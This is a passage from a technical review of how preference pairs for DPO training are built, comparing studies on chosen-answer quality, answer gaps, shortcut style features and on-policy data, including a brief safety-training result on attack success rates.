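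The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Han and colleagues choose pairs that together cover many differences between answers, while Oh and colleagues test a method that looks for uncertain prompts and wide gaps. Wide gaps also did poorly in the AIR experiments, though those gaps were in a judge's scores. Oh and colleagues tested only this one active method, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about methods based on coverage.

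Whether selecting pairs is worthwhile also depends on who labels them. A model can label more pairs in the three extra minutes of computing that selection adds to each cycle, so with a model as judge it is sensible to start with random pairs from many different prompts. The extra computing could be a small expense compared with paying people to read and compare the answers. Selection in the style of Han and colleagues is therefore most worth trying for a single batch of human labels, where the developer can calculate the design once before annotation starts.

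## Whether the quality of the preferred answer or the difference between the two matters more

The AIR experiments suggest that the quality of the chosen answer matters independently of its margin over the rejected one. Good answers are harder to obtain than a clear difference, because they usually require large models and a strong judge, while a developer can create a clear difference by pairing a small model's answers with those of an even smaller one. The findings of two 2025 studies conflict on whether a dataset needs good chosen answers or a clear difference, although both studies trained the same model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after SFT.

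### The case for the chosen answer

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, start from the policy that would make the DPO loss as small as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_c(y \mid x)$ is the share of chosen answers to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ is the share of rejected answers that are $y$. The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. DPO multiplies an answer's original probability by the ratio of its chosen share to its rejected share, and a small $\beta$ exaggerates this ratio.

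The formula follows from how often each record appears. If chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently, the record "$y_1$ over $y_2$" appears with frequency $\pi_c(y_1)\pi_r(y_2)$, and the opposite record with frequency $\pi_c(y_2)\pi_r(y_1)$. The odds that $y_1$ wins are the first frequency divided by the second, which equals $\pi_c(y_1)/\pi_r(y_1)$ divided by $\pi_c(y_2)/\pi_r(y_2)$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score of an answer $y$ is therefore $\log(\pi_c(y)/\pi_r(y))$, and DPO fits the policy to that score.

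Suppose an email dataset contains only three kinds of summary:

| Summary | Reference model | Among chosen | Among rejected | Ratio | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, two sentences | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 51.7% | over 99.9% |
| B: accurate, five sentences | 50% | 30% | 30% | 1 | 43.1% | under 0.1% |
| C: wrong date | 30% | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 5.2% | almost 0% |

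The derivation doesn't require annotators to follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it makes three other assumptions. Chosen and rejected answers must be independent, which fails when a developer takes the best and worst of the same four answers. The policy must be able to represent any distribution, and training must reach the minimum of the loss. The formula is also undefined for any answer that appears in neither the chosen nor the rejected set, because its ratio is zero divided by zero.

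Pan and colleagues conclude that the chosen answers matter most, but this doesn't follow from the formula alone, because doubling an answer's share of the chosen answers has the same effect as halving its share of the rejected ones. They also argue that many changes to the rejected answers make no practical difference. If summaries with a wrong date make up 1% of the chosen answers, the ratio of their chosen share to their rejected share is 0.025 when they make up 40% of the rejected answers and 0.017 when they make up 60%. DPO nearly eliminates them in both cases.

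To test this, Pan and colleagues collected five answers per prompt and had a Skywork reward model rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then fixed one side of the pair and varied the other. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results, averaged over three runs:

| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | | 12.7 | 12.7 |
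| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback prompts, lowering the quality of the chosen answer from best to low reduced the score by 10.7 points, while raising the quality of the rejected answer from worst to high reduced it by only 2.9. The difference was smaller on the other four tests, which cover mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and checkable instructions. Their average fell from 71.2 to 68.3 with worse chosen answers and to 69.1 with better rejected ones. On Open Assistant prompts, the chosen answer still mattered much more, with a fall of 2.4 points when it was worse, compared with 0.3 when the rejected answer was better.

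Changing the quality of one answer in a pair also changes the gap between the two answers, so Pan and colleagues built six more datasets to separate these effects. The reward model's scores are negative here, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Chosen answer's average score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
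| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the gap between the two answers was roughly constant, each extra point in the chosen answer's score raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.3 to 4.0 points. When the chosen answers were held constant, each extra point of gap raised it by 0.3 to 0.9 points, which could be chance. This is the best evidence that the chosen answer's quality matters more than the gap, at least for chat quality, which AlpacaEval tests.

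In a final experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the chosen ones and had the current policy write the rejected ones throughout training. They show that for small $\beta$ this is almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers. Because a policy's probabilities add up to 1, the updates that lower the probability of its own sampled answers cancel out on average, leaving mainly the updates that raise the probability of the chosen answers. On UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for SFT on the same chosen answers.

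SFT alone therefore achieved nearly everything that DPO did. The best answers must have been far better than the policy's own, so it is unsurprising that their quality mattered. This result does not show what happens when the chosen answers are no better than what the policy already writes.

### The case for the difference

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some preference pairs can improve a policy even when the chosen answer is no better than the policy's own. Imitating the chosen answer would then have no effect or make the policy worse, but the difference between the chosen and rejected answers indicates the direction in which to improve.

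In their simplest test, they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on answers with a known number of bold headings, then counted the bold headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

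Both answers in the "3 over 2" pairs had fewer headings than the model normally wrote. SFT on them lowered the count, while DPO raised it to 81, making nearly every word a heading. The optimum in Pan and colleagues' formula can't predict this, since no answer in the data had that many headings. The model seems to have learned that more headings are better, and nothing in the pairs indicated an upper limit. SFT can also overshoot. For example, training on answers with nine headings raised the count to 24.6.

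The same effect could help with the email. If a policy writes four-sentence summaries, training it on pairs where the preferred summary has five sentences and the rejected one has seven might teach it to write two or three. It might also learn to write only one, so this method needs a check on how short the summaries get.

Geng and colleagues also tested overall quality, which is harder to measure than the number of headings. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model whose Chatbot Arena rating was close to or above Llama 3.2 3B's. On the remaining pairs, SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it slightly, to 64.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO raised it slightly, to 59.0.

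Another test used the 8B model's own answers as the chosen ones and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4 gain could be chance, but the drop with reversed labels supports the view that the direction of the difference matters.

The most practical result concerns Tülu 3, whose developers had collected answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts but used no judge. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, which took about 6% as much computation as generating the original answers. DPO on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. GPT-4o preferred the 3B model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs,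 and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave 62.9.

Qwen 2.5 3B averaged 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the policy it was helping to train. The average hides large differences, however:

| Test | Policy before DPO | Qwen 2.5 3B | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
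| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 61.2 | 31.5 | 62.0 |

Qwen, which wrote the chosen answers, was twice as good as the policy at competition mathematics, so the policy could have gained there by imitation. IFEval is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because Qwen scored seven points below the policy and the policy still gained seven. AlpacaEval also supports it, since the trained policy scored twice as high as Qwen. On DROP, the policy made no real gain, but it didn't fall towards Qwen's much lower score either.

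Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that results improved with the gap between the paired models' average GPT-4o ratings up to about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered only up to about the policy's own level. The policy gained only 2.1 points when the chosen answers came from Qwen 1.5B, which was 11.4 points weaker than the policy. Pairing the 72B model with the 14B or 32B model made the policy worse. In those runs the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell, and since even the rejected answers were better than the policy's own, training may have suppressed good behaviour.

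They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier we can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. The closer the arrow points to the true direction, the more accurate the classifier. Training a student to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's moves the student's arrow in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's. That direction points partly towards the true one even if neither teacher is very accurate, because the better teacher's arrow is closer to the true direction.

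The student improves if this useful part outweighs any part that reinforces its own mistakes. With many dimensions, the mistakes of randomly drawn teachers have little in common with the student's. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training also has to stop before the teachers' mistakes build up. The argument's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are random, since two real models can differ in the same irrelevant way on every prompt.

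### Olmo 3's preference data

At the end of 2025, Ettinger and colleagues used the idea at scale for Olmo 3. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, for the reasoning models and for part of the preference data for the models that answer directly. Ettinger and colleagues call steps that widen the difference between the two answers critical to the quality of the pairs.

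DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model's scores for chat and mathematics but not for checkable instructions. Its chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model, a strong source for a policy of that size, so the pairs combined high quality with a wide gap. Such pairs can therefore work in a leading open model, but we can't tell from these results whether the quality or the gap matters more.

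The data for the models that answer directly also included pairs labelled by a judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) interprets the Olmo 3 results as evidence that the two kinds of pair complement each other.

Ettinger and colleagues noticed that always preferring the larger model's answers also rewarded length, because that model wrote longer answers. In the chat and multi-turn data, they kept only pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens. The sycophancy results in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* suggest that length was probably not the only unwanted difference.

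### When the author gives the label away

Curci and colleagues turned this concern into a general objection in October 2026. If one model writes every chosen answer, any trait that distinguishes its answers from the other model's predicts the label. DPO can then lower its loss by training the policy to reproduce that trait instead of giving better answers.

To measure the problem, take a feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points. Someone who sees only this feature tries to guess which answer in each pair was chosen. They pick the answer with bullet points, and toss a coin if both answers have them or neither does. Suppose the model behind the chosen answers uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other model 30%:

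| Which answers have bullet points | Share of pairs | Correct guesses, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.07 |

The guesser is right 75% of the time without reading a word. With $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the two models' rates, the same sum is

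$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If a feature is harmless, guessing the preferred answer from that feature alone will be right 50% of the time. Only the size of the gap between preferred and rejected answers matters, because the guessing rule can be reversed if the rejected answers have the feature more often. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the same two models have the same habits on all of them. Accuracy can also be 50% overall when the feature is still a problem. If one model uses more bullet points in mathematics and the other uses more in conversation, the gaps may cancel overall, but a policy can learn a separate shortcut for each kind of prompt.

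When many models write the answers and a judge picks the better one, the same model sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, which weakens the link between a model's habits and the chosen or rejected label. Curci and colleagues point out that the link remains if better models generally share a habit, such as writing longer answers.

They tested this with the preference data for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was built using many models and a judge. They kept the prompts and generated new answers with five pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, making one dataset per pair and always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. The original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. The five single-pair datasets changed it by −0.14 points on average, with a range of −0.88 to +0.67.

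The shortcuts were easy to find. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, while in the original data the chosen answer was longer in 55%. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference, but on school mathematics problems, a classifier that saw only eleven formatting features still ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair of models, the figure was 100%.

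During training, policies also learned to distinguish chosen from rejected answers much more reliably on single-pair data than on the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. We would expect this pattern from a shortcut. However, Curci and colleagues didn't remove the shortcuts and retrain, so they have not shown directly that the habits caused the poor results.

Researchers tested whether more variety would help. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results, then, without using a judge, took the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one.

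| Policy | Original data, with a judge | One pair of models (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Adding variety closed between a sixth and two fifths of the gap to the original data for the first three policies, and none of it for Mistral. Even this improvement may not come entirely from variety, because the new datasets also changed the quality of the answers. Most of the gap remains, and the judge may explain it, because a judge picks the better answer to each prompt, while a ranking of models is right only on average.

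The learning rates complicate the comparison. Single-pair data often damaged the policy badly at ordinary learning rates, so Curci and colleagues allowed rates as low as a tenth of the lowest one they tried on the original data. A policy barely changes at such low rates, which may be why so many single-pair results are close to zero.

### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

Shortcuts may matter most in safety training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using the same 10,000 prompts and different sources of answers. They then made 100 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest of five harm scores. The averages over the six models are:

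| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who picked the winner | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policy | Reward model | 14% |
| Any of 11 models | Any of 11 models | Reward model | 22% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | People | 26% |
| GPT-4o | Policy | Nobody, GPT-4o always wins | 54% |
| Larger open model | Policy | Nobody, larger model always wins | 55% |

Neither simple position easily explains these results. Pairs with a chosen answer from GPT-4o and a rejected answer from a 7-billion-parameter model should have good chosen answers and a clear difference, yet training on them produced much less safe policies than training on the policy's own answers. With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier separated chosen from rejected answers with hardly any overlap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy learned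 to recognise GPT-4o's style.

But the labels may also explain the differences in the table. Attack rates were between 14% and 26% when a person or a reward model had compared the two answers, and above 50% when neither had. The models had already gone through SFT on safety data, so some of their own answers would have been proper refusals, and always preferring GPT-4o's answer puts those refusals in the rejected field. The first two rows are a fairer comparison because a reward model picked the winner in both. In those rows, using the policy's own answers led to lower attack rates for all six models, by eight percentage points on average.

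Wang and colleagues tried to find the shortcut in a similar dataset, which paired the original dataset's chosen answers with the policy's own. Matching the answers' average lengths changed the attack rate from 51% to 49%, removing formatting marks changed it to 60%, and matching relevance to 53%. With 100 requests, differences of this size could be due to chance, so none of the three changes clearly lowered the attack rate. Olmo 3's length limit may therefore remove one shortcut and leave others.

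The source of the answers made almost no difference on five general benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense using questions with fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about whether single-pair data is good for writing or conversation.

### Wanted and unwanted differences

If some differences between two answers are useful and others are distractions, a developer could look for pairs in which the useful ones dominate. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score for this, the distance-calibrated reward margin:

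$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1}$$

The numerator represents the wanted difference and grows with $\Delta r$, the reward model's margin between the chosen and the rejected answer. The denominator represents the total difference. $\Delta e$ is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other, and $\Delta p$ is the distance between their log-probabilities under the reference model.

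In the email example, A and C differ only in "Thursday 12" and "Friday 13". If the margin is 1, the edit distance is 2 and the log-probabilities differ by 8, the score is 0.231 / 11 = 0.021. The long, flattering summary D might lose to A by a margin of 2, but with an edit distance of 90 and a log-probability difference of 59, the score for A over D is only 0.381 / 150 = 0.003. The pair with the smaller margin scores higher because its summaries differ almost entirely in accuracy.

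DCRM can give a low score to a useful pair. Suppose a user prefers summary A to summary B because B has three sentences the user didn't want. Training on this pair teaches the policy to be brief, but DCRM scores the pair low because it counts the extra sentences as irrelevant differences.

Huang and Goyal trained models on several kinds of preference pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. Their most useful comparison is between two datasets that contain the same two answers to each prompt, one from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B. In the first dataset, a reward model picked the preferred answer. In the second, Gemma's answer was always the preferred one.

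| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B, AlpacaEval | Llama 2 7B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model picks | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always wins | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Policy's own answers, reward model picks | 22.8 | 22.4 |

The reward model preferred Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, so the first two datasets disagree on about 30% of their labels. For Llama 3.2, that difference lowered performance by almost ten points and left the model worse than before training, although its Arena-Hard score still rose. The chosen answers contained more emojis when they always came from Gemma, and the trained models adopted the stylistic differences.

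Curci and colleagues' measure suggests why reversing a few labels can help so much. If Gemma used emojis in 80% of its answers and Mistral in 30%, and Gemma always won, someone could guess the winner from emojis alone 75% of the time. If a reward model that ignores emojis prefers Gemma in only 70% of pairs, the average gap in emoji use between winning and losing answers falls from 50 points to 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50 = 20, and the guess is right only 60% of the time. The reward model also corrects the labels on pairs where Mistral's answer was better, so this experiment can't separate the harm done by shortcuts from the harm done by wrong labels.

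Across many datasets, the average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose pairs from existing answers. This raised Llama 3.2's result with its own answers from 22.8 to 24.8 but made no difference for Llama 2. They suspect that Llama 2's answers to a prompt are so alike that reselecting them changes little. The reward margin is still essential. Without it, the method picks pairs that barely differ, and Llama 2's result fell to 14.8.

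### Which disagreements remain

The choice of benchmark explains part of the dispute between Pan and Geng. Pan and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from AlpacaEval, which makes up only one eleventh of Geng and colleagues' average, so a ten-point effect there would move that average by less than one point. The two studies may also differ in the size of the quality gap between the two answers. Geng and colleagues found that the gap stops mattering above a certain size, and most of Pan and colleagues' pairs may already have been above it. The published gaps can't confirm this because the two groups used different scales.

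Even so, the results on AlpacaEval itself are hard to reconcile. Starting from the same model, Pan and colleagues scored 25.8 with low-ranked chosen answers and 36.5 with the best ones. Geng and colleagues scored 36.1 with chosen answers from a model that scores only 17.8 itself. They used more than six times as many prompts, which may have helped. A fixed pair of models may also differ in much the same way on every prompt, making the training signal unusually consistent. That consistency would help or harm the trained model depending on whether the larger model's tendencies are good.

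Geng and colleagues' results conflict more sharply with Curci and colleagues', and the choice of benchmark doesn't explain why. Curci and colleagues' result for OLMo 2 1B is an average over four tests of mathematics, truthfulness and following checkable instructions. On Geng and colleagues' versions of those tests, single-pair data raised Tülu 3 8B's average score by 9.3 points and OLMo 2 7B's by 6.1. For OLMo 2 7B, single-pair data also matched preference data from many models and a judge, but Curci and colleagues found that it fell almost five points short of such data for OLMo 2 1B.

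The remaining explanations are policy size, training settings and the choice of models that write the answers. Curci and colleagues trained policies with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but those had already been trained beyond SFT or gained little even from the original data. They also didn't test preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's answers to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's, the pairing that worked best for Geng and colleagues. Training OLMo 2 1B and 7B on that pairing and on one of Curci and colleagues' pairings, with the same range of learning rates, would show which explanation is right.

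Until someone runs that experiment, developers can easily check their own single-pair data by training a simple classifier on the length and formatting of a few thousand answers, then measuring how often it identifies the chosen answer in new pairs. If it usually does, they can add answers from other models or have a judge pick the winner for each prompt. For safety data, a judge is worth using in any case, because the larger model's answer isn't always the safer one.

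## Why the model's own answers are normally used

In the safety experiments, the policies with the lowest attack rates had trained on pairs of their own answers. Rafailov and colleagues designed the original DPO pipeline around such pairs, and the developers of LLM-jp-4 used only these. Using a model's own answers is expensive because a developer has to generate and label new ones for every new model, while a set of other models' answers can be reused to train any number of policies. Olmo 3's reasoning models, for example, trained on pairs written by two Qwen models. The reasons for using a model's own answers depend on several claims about how DPO learns, and each claim has exceptions.

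### What counts as an own answer

A dataset can be closer to or further from the policy's own writing:

| Where the two answers come from | Example |
|---|---|
| The current policy, which writes new answers at every step or round | Training that alternates between sampling and DPO |
| The model at the start of training, which writes all answers once | The original DPO pipeline, LLM-jp-4 |
| One from the policy and one from elsewhere | GPT-4o's answer preferred to the policy's |
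| Both from elsewhere | UltraFeedback, Olmo 3's reasoning data |

Researchers use "on-policy" in different senses. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, apply it to any answer from the policy or from the SFT model it started as. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, reserve "on-policy sampling" for methods that draw new answers from the current policy during training. In their terms, DPO on a fixed dataset is an offline method, even if the policy's starting version generated every answer. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses "off-policy" for training on answers that the policy generated in the first of five rounds. So one study can report that on-policy data performed better and another that off-policy data performed worse, when both may have tested the same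 kind of dataset against different alternatives.

For someone building a dataset, the useful distinction is whether the answers come from the model being trained (or its version at the start of the current round) or from another source. Even the model's own answers become slightly outdated as soon as DPO changes the policy, because they were sampled from an earlier version.

### DPO starts from the reference model's answers

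In the original DPO pipeline, the reference model generates both answers in each pair. When an existing dataset's answers came from a model that is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest extra SFT to reduce the mismatch between that model and the reference model.

The loss does not require such a match, however. The loss on a pair is lowest when the policy's predicted preference equals the annotators' actual one, as in the example of 73 votes out of 100. A pair that appears ten times as often contributes ten times as much to the total loss, but the same predicted preference still minimizes its loss. A policy that could fit every pair at once would therefore end up the same regardless of who wrote the answers, provided that the dataset covered every possible answer. Tajwar and colleagues similarly note that different preference training methods aim, in theory, at the same best policy,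 but that reaching it would take full coverage and infinite computation.

No real dataset covers every possible answer. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, and even a short summary of an email has more possible wordings than anyone could list. With so few labels, the policy has to generalize to all the other answers, and the answers a developer collects affect how it does so. The theoretical objection does show that DPO can work without the model's own answers. The remaining question is whether collecting them is the best use of a limited number of labels.

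### Labels are most useful on answers the policy would write

When the pairs come from the policy itself, more of the labels address the mistakes it often makes. Suppose that 30% of the policy's email summaries are too long and 2% get the date wrong, while for another model 2% are too long and 30% get the date wrong. In 1,000 pairs from the policy, only one of the two summaries is too long in about 420 pairs, and only one has a wrong date in about 40. In 1,000 pairs from the other model, these counts are reversed, so most of the informative labels would teach the policy to avoid a mistake it seldom makes. Han and colleagues' formula for choosing pairs follows the same logic, since it gives higher scores to pairs that differ in whatever varies most among the policy's answers.

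Pan and colleagues offer a more formal version, a theorem about coverage. They calculate how one training step changes an answer's log-probability relative to the reference model:

$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \approx 2\alpha\beta\, d(y)\,\big[W(y) - W_\theta(y)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $d(y)$ is how often the answer $y$ appears in the data, whether preferred or rejected. $W(y)$ is the probability that annotators prefer $y$ to the answers it is paired with in the data, and $W_\theta(y)$ is the policy's prediction of that probability.

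Suppose summary A wins 80% of its comparisons. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and predicts 50% for every pair, so the bracket is 0.3 and A gets a push upwards. The push shrinks as the policy's prediction approaches 80%, and would turn negative if the prediction exceeded 80%. As the coverage theorem states, a summary that appears nowhere in the data has $d(y) = 0$ and gets no push, however good it is.

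Taken at face value, the theorem only partly supports using the model's own answers. It supports using them as the rejected answers, and using better answers, from any source, as the chosen ones. Pan and colleagues argue that a dataset should contain *good* answers, since DPO cannot otherwise promote them. If the policy writes poor summaries, its own samples will cover its faults well and good summaries badly, while a stronger model's answers would do the reverse.

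The proof also treats the policy as a table with a separately updated entry for each answer, which real policies are not. Even in such a table, the probabilities must add up to 1, so if the answers in the data lose probability overall, the uncovered answers, those outside the data, must gain it. A real network also shares parameters between answers, so training on covered answers can greatly change the probabilities of uncovered ones. Without this sharing, DPO could teach the model nothing about prompts outside the dataset, because none of the answers to them would be covered. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings, the model learned to write 81 headings per answer from pairs with two or three.

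Li and Khashabi tested whether, among answers written by other models, those closer to the policy's own writing make better training data. They ranked UltraFeedback pairs by the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy's starting version gave the two answers, then trained on the top 10% to 50%. Picking the pairs with the highest total reward worked better at every size except 50%. The test may be slightly biased against closeness to the policy, because each additional token lowers an answer's log-probability and the ranking will therefore tend to pick short answers. Still, it suggests that when other models wrote the answers, it is better to choose pairs for their quality than for how likely the policy was to write them.

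### Rejecting an answer the policy never writes

Training against a mistake the policy almost never makes, like those in some of the edited answers described earlier, is wasted effort. It may also do damage, because it changes shared parameters that affect answers no annotator has compared.

This is one way *likelihood displacement* can arise, in which the chosen answers lose probability even as their lead over the rejected ones grows, as happened in the small Olmo model. In a toy example, DPO can adjust only one thing about the policy, which is how strongly it favors short or long answers. Another model supplies a pair in which a five-sentence summary beats a seven-sentence one, and the policy seldom writes either. To widen the gap between them, DPO makes every additional sentence less probable. In the next table, each of the two training stages halves an answer's probability once for each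 of its sentences, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

| Summary | At the start | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, without the deadline | 10% | 21.5% | 37.9% |
| Two sentences, complete | 58% | 62.2% | 55.0% |
| Three sentences, complete | 30% | 16.1% | 7.1% |
| Five sentences (chosen) | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Seven sentences (rejected) | 0.5% | 0.02% | under 0.001% |
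| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| DPO loss, with β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.626 | 0.564 |

The loss has fallen because the chosen summary, which was three times as probable as the rejected one, is now 48 times as probable. But the probabilities of both have fallen almost to zero. The largest gain in probability went to another summary, which leaves out the deadline and which no annotator ever compared with any other.

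Sampling pairs from the policy itself would have exposed this problem. If the policy writes the one-sentence summary 10% of the time, then 1 − 0.9² = 19% of pairs contain at least one. An annotator who notices that the deadline is missing will reject that summary in favour of a longer one, and training on those pairs raises the policy's preference for longer summaries again.

Using the model's own answers makes displacement less dangerous but doesn't prevent it. Two samples from the same policy may be nearly identical, in which case DPO affects both in almost the same way. Displacement also isn't always harmful. In the toy example, the complete two-sentence summary gains probability in the first stage, although nobody judged that summary either. Geng and colleagues relied on this sort of movement when they improved Tülu 3 with pairs from two small Qwen models. A developer who uses other models'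 answers assumes that moving the policy in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one will also improve it. That assumption can hold, but the developer can't tell from the training data whether it has.

### Two answers from the same author

When the same model writes both answers, differences in style between models can't reveal which answer the annotator preferred. This removes the shortcut that Curci and colleagues found in pairs where the preferred answer always comes from the larger model.

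Taking both answers from any single model gives the same protection, though. A developer could sample two answers from GPT-4o and have a judge pick the better one, and authorship would not reveal which answer was preferred. This is a reason to avoid datasets in which one model's answers are always preferred to another's, but it gives little guidance on which model should write the answers.

Two answers from the same model can still differ in unwanted ways. One is usually longer, and an annotator who prefers longer answers will keep choosing it. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) finds that policies trained on their own answers became wordier, and attributes this to the reward model that picked the winners. Answers from the same model can also be too similar. Li and Khashabi point out that they often begin the same way, which is consistent with Huang and Goyal's suspicion about Llama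 2.

### Experiments in favour of own answers

In 2024, Tajwar and colleagues made the best-known early case for using the model's own answers. They compared training methods on simple decision problems, artificial language tasks, and full-scale tasks built from the AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback datasets. Methods that drew new answers from the current policy, or that pushed down the probability of bad answers, did better than methods that only imitated good answers. Doing both helped further.

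Tajwar and colleagues also described when new samples are worth generating. If the best answers are unlikely under the reference model, sampling from the policy generally helps, because each round moves the policy a little closer to those answers and makes them easier to find. If the reference model already writes good answers often, imitating the good answers in a fixed dataset can be enough. This is evidence for resampling during training. It is weaker evidence for using a dataset that the starting model writes once, because they classify DPO on such data as an offline method.

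The ablation in *Tülu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) is closer to the choice most developers face. It compared training only on other models' answers with training on a mixture drawn equally from the policy and the other models. The mixture gave a higher average score. The ablation tested adding the policy's own answers to a varied pool, and the final recipe kept the other models' answers.

*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* compares DPO with several variants, and every method did better when trained on the model's own answers than on other models' answers. Variants that drop the reference model benefited most. When trained on other models' answers, they were unstable and often made the policy worse, which fits the idea that the reference model keeps the policy close to its starting point when the data come from other models.

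Results are less consistent for pairs in which the policy wrote only one of the two answers. *3D-Properties* (2024) tests such pairs on MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. In one version, both answers in each pair came from eight attempts the policy made at the problem. In the other, the worked solution was the chosen answer and the policy's own attempt was the rejected one. The policy trained on the second version scored 3.2 to 4.3 points lower in all four reported comparisons. The worked solutions should be at least as correct as anything the policy wrote, so answer quality is unlikely to explain the gap. The policy may have learned to write like the solutions without learning to solve the problems. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in safety training when GPT-4o's answer was always chosen over the policy's.

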